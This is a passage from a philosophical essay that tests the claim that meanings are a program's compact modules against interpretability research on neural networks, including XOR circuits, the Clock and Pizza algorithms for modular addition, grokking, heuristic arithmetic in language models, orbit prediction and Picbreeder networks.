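Baum could adopt this theory of implementation, and it suits him because whether one part of a system can call another already depends on what would happen if it did. But Chalmers's conditions limit which programs a system runs without reducing them to one. A laptop running the calendar program also runs an interpreter and a long series of machine instructions, all with the right causal structure. Each of the three versions of the calendar program would meet these conditions on a machine built to run it, and it isn't obvious that an engineer given only the machine would always arrive at the same version as its designer.

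### One small network and its many explanations

Neural network researchers apply a test much like Chalmers's. They run a network on two inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Suppose they think a network adds the number of steps to the month's number, then subtracts 12 if the sum is over 12. They could run it on "six months after August", copy in the activity that represents the sum from "two months after January", and see whether the answer changes from February to March. The proportion of swaps that give the predicted output is called interchange intervention accuracy.

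In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of some networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical operations in more than one way. For example, it could check for "either, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

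They first removed parts of the network and tested whether the rest could still compute XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations that matched the neurons' activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using swaps to search for them in the network. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways.

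As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one fit by the second method, and none had exactly one interpretation by the first. Preferring explanations that used the fewest parts of the network still left more than one.

The first method probably overstates the problem, because a circuit that can compute XOR with the rest of the network removed is not necessarily the one the whole network uses. The second method is harder to dismiss because it intervenes on the network while it runs, and it still could not distinguish between two algorithms.

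XOR is a poor test of the identity claim, though. Its complete lookup table has four entries of one bit each, and no program can be much shorter than that. Baum would have no reason to say that the network means anything, so it wouldn't matter to him that its modules are indefinite. He would expect the number of explanations to fall as a network of fixed size is trained on more tasks and has to share its parts among them. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number fell significantly up to four operations and then showed no clear change.

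They also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each did those layers' part of the task perfectly, so size and realistic data don't automatically solve the problem, though this network was still trained on only one task.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation of a network if the one they have lets them predict and control it. An engineer can reasonably take this view, but someone who holds the identity claim can't do so as easily, because she says that the modules are the meanings, not just a useful way to describe the system. She would have to add, perhaps following Dennett, that having a meaning is just a matter of being usefully described as having it.

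### Mappings that do the computing themselves

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers have to decide which patterns of activity count as which values of the algorithm's variables. They may assign each variable to its own neurons. More often, they allow a linear mapping, in which a variable corresponds to directions in activity space and many neurons contribute to each direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigated what happens when researchers may use any reversible mapping.

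Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, and must have some activity that leads to each possible output. The algorithm's steps must fit into the order of the network's layers. Finally, the network must get the task right. The researchers think these assumptions are reasonable for language models, although some can fail.

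This is roughly because a sufficiently powerful mapping can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. The network's activity still identifies the input, so the mapping can in effect recover the input, calculate the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and choose some activity that makes the network produce the required output. This resembles Putnam's labelling of the rock, but it passes tests in which researchers swap activity between runs. Excluding trivial cases therefore requires a limit on the mapping as well as the right behaviour under such interventions.

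Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They tested an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the names, and looked for this algorithm in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task. But with a powerful mapping, the algorithm fitted models of every size with 100% accuracy even before training, when their parameters were still random.

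These models had learned nothing about names, so the order of the names can't have been any module's function. Anyone who accepted the fit as proof of a module would also have to accept the calendar in the rock.

The same experiments suggest how to tell the difference. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mappings on sentences with names absent from the mappings' training data, accuracy was low because the mappings had largely memorised particular names. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer mapping worked almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, while simpler mappings came to work only as the model learned. A linear mapping's accuracy followed the model's performance most closely, although it was sometimes higher.

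A natural remedy from Baum's theory is to count the mapping's length as part of the description. The rock's mapping needs a new entry for every minute, and a mapping that memorises names needs one for every name, so both grow as fast as the list of cases. A mapping based on something the network really uses can stay the same length as cases are added. The difference in length eventually exceeds 2c, so the choice of language can't reverse the result. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Description length excludes the rock, but it won't provide that balance when competing descriptions are close in length.

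### The Clock and the Pizza

Trained networks can also solve the same task in ways that seem really different. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Many of the networks arranged the numbers around circles, but they didn't all use the circles in the same way.

An ordinary clock face illustrates the two methods. To add 10 and 3, the Clock algorithm adds their angles, 300° and 90°. The total, 390°, is the same as 30°, so the answer is 1. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers and finds the sum from the line through the centre on which that point lies. For example, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4 on a clock. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2 and the midpoint of the third lies towards 8, so all three are on the line that runs from 2 through the centre to 8.

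The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that the Clock doesn't have. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. The formulas for the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c show the difference:

```
Clock:  cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza:  |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))
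```

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the second formula shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair opposite each other on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

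The algorithm a network learned depended largely on its attention, a mechanism that lets one input control how much the network uses another. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention makes possible. In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. A similar network with ordinary attention used the Clock. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, though some may have combined the two. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circles.

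All these networks learned from the same sums and answered them correctly. If their meanings are the parts of their programs, and those parts differ, then "plus" would seem to mean different things in different networks.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to carry out one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For instance, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

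A prime number such as 59 can't be split into smaller cycles like this, so the networks use approximate clues. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on one of the circles, and combining several circles picks out the right answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if the neurons' activity follows simple waves, the number of circles needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They tested networks with one to four layers and many settings. In a wide range of cases, they could replace the neurons' activity with the waves their theory predicts without reducing the network's accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which does have smaller cycles, the networks had some tendency to use the exact clues.

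In a later paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compare hundreds of circuits and conclude that networks with fixed and with adjustable attention implement the same algorithm. They study all the neurons that contribute to a representation as a single group and find that these representations have equivalent shapes in both kinds of network.

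Most of the evidence on the two sides is compatible. The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared differ in measurable ways, such as which sums they do worse on when only one circle is left, but they may still share a more general structure. Whether that would mean they implement the same algorithm depends on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include, and evidence about the networks doesn't settle that.

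The abstract algorithm also leaves out some programs that add correctly. The calendar program finds a remainder by repeated subtraction and doesn't combine partial clues, so it doesn't use the abstract algorithm. Some one-layer networks use every available circle (29 when the modulus is 59) instead of a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why an extra layer changes this. A defender who relies on the abstract algorithm can say that the Clock and Pizza networks mean the same by "plus", but she still needs something more general to include the calendar program.

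Past disagreement over which algorithm networks learn is also a reason for caution. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed a general algorithm for a family of tasks that includes modular addition and rearranging lists. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained under identical conditions to rearrange lists, and found a different algorithm.

### How much agreement the identity claim needs

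A more hopeful reply is that learners who live in the same world will end up with much the same concepts. The way children learn words supports this. Suppose a child could observe only 20 yes-or-no features of an animal. There would be about a million combinations, and a new word could apply to any set of them. If she considered every set equally likely, she would learn about only one combination from each example, so she would need about a million examples to learn "cow". Real children often need only a few, so they must already have a fairly small set of concepts that a word could mean, and the adult's concept must usually be in that set or close to one that is.

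This fits Baum's view that learning a word mostly means labelling an existing module. People with very different concepts would also find it hard to talk to each other.

Two learners' concepts have to match if they meet two conditions. Suppose Alice sorts animals into kinds so that, once she knows an animal's kind, its sound tells her nothing more about its shape. Suppose Bob can recognise each of his own kinds by sound alone and also by shape alone. If one of Alice's kinds contained animals from two of Bob's, the sound of an animal in that kind would reveal which of Bob's kinds it belonged to, and would therefore tell her something more about its shape. This contradicts the first assumption, so each of Alice's kinds must fall within one of Bob's. If both learners' kinds meet both conditions, the two sets of kinds match exactly.

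The argument assumes that Alice and Bob have the same expectations about animals and divide their experience into the same features, such as sound and shape. It works best for things like cows, whose properties go together regardless of people's interests. It doesn't work for "weed", because whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants. People may also agree about cows partly because they have similar brains, in which case a machine might not share their concepts.

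In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that different neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality. They argued that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly match in which things they represent as similar. This match couldn't come from having human brains, but it could come partly from training on pictures and texts that people chose to produce.

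However, programs can agree about which things are similar and still have different modules. The three versions of the calendar program treat the same months as neighbours but divide the work differently. The argument about Alice and Bob has the same limit, since it shows that their kinds match but not that they recognise them by the same procedure. It would better support the view that meanings are in the values passed between a program's parts than the view that they are in the parts themselves.

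Ordinary words are somewhat vague, so the identity claim allows modules to be somewhat vague too, as long as they are vague in the same places. For example, the meaning of "month" doesn't seem to depend on whether `month` or `move` does the adding. But a defender of the claim can't decide which differences between modules matter by asking which ones affect meaning, because she would be using meanings to pick out the modules that are supposed to be those meanings.

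She could get an independent standard from description length. A difference in structure would count only if it shortens the program by an amount that keeps growing as the program handles more cases. By this standard, the original calendar program and the version with `move` have the same structure, because both share the step that brings numbers back into range, and the seven-character difference between them never grows. A lookup table has a different structure, because its length grows with every case. McDermott's small steps from program to table would also stop being harmless once the program needed a new entry for each new case.

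On this version of the identity claim, a system's meanings are whatever structure all its sufficiently compact descriptions have in common. Two equally compact descriptions of the same capable system, with equally short mappings, would refute the claim if one had a part for recognising cows and the other had nothing corresponding to it. Nobody has shown that this can't happen. Modular addition gives some reason for optimism, but it is a single task with one rule, and even there researchers had to describe the common structure loosely to fit both the Clock and the Pizza.

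## What has been found inside trained neural networks

The identity claim implies that a neural network can have meanings only if it contains modules that exploit structure in the world. Researchers can check for such modules more directly in an artificial network than in a brain, because they can read and change every weight. If capable networks have no such modules, a defender must deny that the networks' states mean anything, widen the definition of a module, or give up the claim.

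### Baum's doubts about neural networks

Baum wrote, in a sentence that Barbu quotes, that neural networks "are not sufficiently powerful to describe minds", and he recommended more powerful programming languages instead. Barbu couldn't tell whether Baum was treating neural networks as a kind of programming language. If he was, the complaint makes sense, because a network's weights specify a computation and Baum may have thought they were a poor notation for it. Baum also objected, in a passage that Palermo quotes, that backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight should change during training, can't change the learning procedure itself. He thought evolution, in contrast, had improved its own way of learning, for example when sex evolved.

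Networks trained with backpropagation now write working programs, and one has scored above 90% on the first two sets of ARC puzzles. Baum seems to have underestimated them, but he had a point about notation. In an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, activity passes through the layers in a fixed order, so a later layer can't call an earlier one. To use the same step twice in a row while producing a single word, the network has to store it twice. It reuses its weights at every position in a text and for every new word, so a model that writes out its reasoning can repeat a step as often as needed. The architecture may partly explain the duplicated mechanisms researchers find within a single pass.

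### A network that learned to add

The best-understood example is a network trained to do addition modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, much like a lookup table with missing entries. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

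The trained network uses the Clock method of adding angles, on several circles at once. On each circle, the number a has the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets the order of the numbers. The network combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
```

It then gives each possible answer c the Clock's score, cos(w(a + b − c)). With one circle, the right answer scores 1 and the next best scores 0.998, so the network adds up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer to 100 + 20, which is 7, would score 5, and the next best answers, 23 and 104, would score about 2.6.

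Nanda and colleagues found this method by breaking the network's weights down into waves. The weights that represent the input numbers contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any noticeable degree, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The weights that connect the network's 512 main neurons to its scores for the 113 answers responded almost entirely to ten combinations of neurons, a sine and a cosine for each circle. The formula for each combination explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in its activity.

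A close match could still be a side effect of some other method, so the researchers also tested the network by altering it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores made its predictions much worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. When they removed the ten combinations of neurons, the network did worse than it would have by assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. This is strong evidence that the network uses the trigonometric method.

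The same kind of test shows how the circuit formed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and didn't use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed, but removing those frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, because the circuit was forming alongside the memorised answers. The memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after this stage.

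Nanda and colleagues attribute the change largely to weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorising requires, so weight decay favours it. Their networks never grokked this task without weight decay or a similar pressure. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that description length typically falls when a network groks. This fits Baum's argument well, since a pressure for economy replaces something like a table with a procedure that exploits the structure of addition.

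But the network isn't straightforwardly a compact program, because its roughly 227,000 parameters, at 32 bits each, take up more than 80 times as much space as the complete lookup table. The circuit would probably fit into far fewer bits, but as with Wilson's compressed models, a researcher would have to make that short version from the network.

The circuit also lacks a shared module like `wrap`. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mainly follow a single frequency, and 44 of these belong to the circle with k = 14. The network has in effect learned the same procedure five times, with separate neurons for each circle. It resembles the calendar program before anyone moved the repeated loops into a function.

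*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network given modular addition as pictures also groks and combines waves using trigonometric identities. Nanda and colleagues caution that they studied small networks on a task that a single circuit can solve, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

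Language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text, and the way they do it looks less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J as they answered questions such as "226 − 68 =". They found which parts of each model affected the answer by replacing those parts' activity with activity from other questions, such as "21 + 17 =".

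In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the end of the question, and neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. In the later layers, it needed about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the neurons in each layer.

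Most of these neurons follow rules of thumb. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another responds if the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but many of them raise the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". For each of the four operations, they could fit 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

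In a test, disabling all the neurons that followed a given type of rule lowered accuracy on questions where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy usually fell less on other questions. Questions the intact model got wrong had more relevant neurons than questions it got right, so its errors don't come from a shortage of rules. However, the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the questions it got wrong.

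Nothing in the model corresponds to a single procedure for adding, which is awkward for the identity claim. The model isn't a lookup table either. About 500,000 additions have results up to 1,000, so the 3,200 neurons must be reused across many of them. Their rules also use real regularities in arithmetic, such as whether a number is even or roughly how large a result will be. Some neurons only pass on information for later neurons to use, which is close to what a called function does. A defender of the identity claim could count each rule as a small module, but "plus" would then label thousands of parts.

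The contrast with the addition network may also be smaller than it looks. In McCracken and colleagues' account, the neurons in such networks supply approximate clues, and someone who studied them one at a time could easily call them a bag of heuristics too. There is also evidence of sharing in language models. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, so the rest also help with another operation. The 28 adding neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B show the kind of reuse the identity claim predicts.

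Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for rules people would recognise, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a rule to count as following it. Their models read a number such as 226 as a single symbol. A model that read one digit at a time might learn something closer to column addition. The results concern answers a model gives immediately, so they don't show how a model adds when it writes out its working first.

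### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Compact structure is easy to specify in physics. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them, and this one law covers planets, moons and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions for systems it hadn't seen.

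To find out whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers trained it a little further on new tasks and observed how it generalised. If it already had a part that dealt with masses, positions and velocities, it should quickly learn other quantities that depend on them, but it didn't. When they gave it 1% of the forces on the planets in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas. None was close to Newton's law, and three didn't include distance. The same search found the correct law every time when they applied it to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

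The five formulas are weaker evidence than they seem, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so no model could work out the full strength of the force from the orbit alone. However, the test on our own solar system avoided this problem by measuring each planet's force relative to its maximum, and the model still did badly. It also failed in a version with two bodies of comparable mass, where the masses can be worked out from the motion of both.

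Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models that predict moves in the board game Othello. When they trained such a model further to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The models seemed to group together positions that allowed the same moves, which was all their original task required. The method is limited because it measures how a model learns, not what is inside it. It also requires a researcher to propose a structure to test, so a negative result doesn't reveal what the model uses instead.

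In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside networks trained on a simplified version of the orbit task. They traced part of the original failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins, and before training the model had no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors.

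Liu and colleagues' networks learned different things depending on how many of the planet's past positions they could use. The activity of a network that used the last 100 positions contained an almost perfect record of the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, while the activity of one that used only the last two contained an almost perfect record of the gravitational force. The researchers call the first a Keplerian model, after Kepler, who discovered that planets' orbits are ellipses, and the second a Newtonian model, after Newton, who explained why. The Keplerian network made more accurate predictions.

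Liu and colleagues compare fitting a curve to memorising the training data, but this seems unfair when the curve is one of Kepler's ellipses, because a few numbers describe the ellipse and are enough to predict where a planet will be for years to come. That is compact structure by Baum's standard, and a network that uses it is exploiting structure in the world. The force law is better because it also applies to things that don't move in ellipses. A network can therefore lack the concept of force and still have a good module for orbits, so failing to find Newton's law in a network isn't enough to refute the identity claim.

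The evidence for both models is also indirect. Liu and colleagues searched for combinations of neurons whose activity matched a quantity they had chosen in advance. A good match shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses it. When Nanda and colleagues removed the waves from their network, it failed. A similar test on the orbit networks would show whether their predictions depend on the ellipse or the force.

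### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each neuron's activity can be drawn in the same way to show what that neuron contributes.

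The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users chose parents from sets of 15 pictures, and the site produced mutated versions of the networks that had generated those parents. Nobody set a target for the search. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout as the one that generated the skull, gave it random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the picture.

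The two networks look very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons handle features such as the mouth and the eyes. In the trained network, symmetry doesn't appear until the final layer, and the earlier layers contain irregular patterns. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the Picbreeder network, the mouth opened or an eye winked. Varying single weights in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways. They call the trained network's kind of organisation fractured, because the network handles one regularity in several separate places, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others.

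They think the order of learning explains much of the difference. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything like a face, so later versions could build on it. DreamCoder also built its functions for sorting lists from solutions to easier tasks. The type of algorithm may matter less, because earlier researchers who used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to reach a fixed target picture got much more bloated networks than Picbreeder's users did.

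The two skull networks are a small, real example of the comparison Block wanted to make between systems that behave the same but process differently. If meaning is identical to modular structure, the Picbreeder network could have a part that means a mouth while the other network has none. But neither network is a good candidate for having meanings at all, because neither has ever dealt with a skull and it took a person to see one in the picture. Training on a single picture also puts little pressure on a network to use the same parts for different cases. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to find out whether it would learn symmetry, but they haven't done so. They checked their result with other types of neuron and other ways of examining the activity, and they say that extending it to large models is a hypothesis.

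### Searching the weights for modules

In the studies described so far, the researchers had to know roughly what they were looking for, such as waves, rules of thumb or forces. In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed parameter decomposition as a way to find a network's mechanisms without such a guess. The method splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It favours splits in which each component is simple and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. The aim is to minimise description length, so the method is close to the search for modules that Baum's theory requires.

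The method can't show by itself that a network has natural parts, because a procedure that looks for the simplest components will always return some, even if the network has none. Researchers still have to disable a component and check that the expected abilities disappear and the others survive. The result may also depend on how the method measures simplicity, just as the ranking of the calendar programs depended on whether the language had a + sign.

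Another approach is to build networks that are easier to analyze. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections and circuits are easier to trace from input to output. If such a network does a task well using a few clear circuits, then the task doesn't require tangled ones. An ordinary network may still solve the task differently, because the restriction on the weights may be what produced the clear circuits.

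### From a mechanism to a meaning

Even the best of these experiments measures a mechanism and its effects, and calling that mechanism a meaning is a further step. Nanda and colleagues measured ten combinations of neurons and showed that their network can't add without them, but they didn't need to show that the network's states are about numbers. The same weights would work for a wheel with 113 pockets, just as `month` could equally well move musical notes.

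The identity claim makes some predictions that these methods could test. As a network learns more related tasks, it should come to share mechanisms across them instead of adding a new one for each. Damaging a shared mechanism should impair every task that depends on it, as a mistake in `wrap` would, but leave unrelated abilities intact. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are a promising start. The claim would gain more support if the same held for concepts such as cause or ownership, which arise in far more varied situations than addition does.

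A capable system with a fractured internal structure would count against identifying meaning with modular structure. Kumar and colleagues give an example of what to look for. When they asked GPT-3 to add up pencils, pens and erasers, it answered correctly three times out of three, but with chickens, ducks and geese it was wrong all three times. GPT-4 gets such questions right whatever the objects are. They point out that this could mean it has a single procedure for adding things up, or separate procedures that now cover more cases.

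One could test whether a current model uses a shared module to add up different things by disabling the neurons it uses to add up pencils and then asking it to add up chickens. If it failed on both, it would probably have a shared module. If it still got the chickens right, and the same thing happened with many other concepts, it would be hard to defend the view that meaning can be identified with modules. A defender could deny that the model means anything by "three", although it uses the word correctly in every situation anyone has tried. Or she could count each separate procedure as a module, but without some limit on how narrow a module may be, every entry in a lookup table would count as one too.
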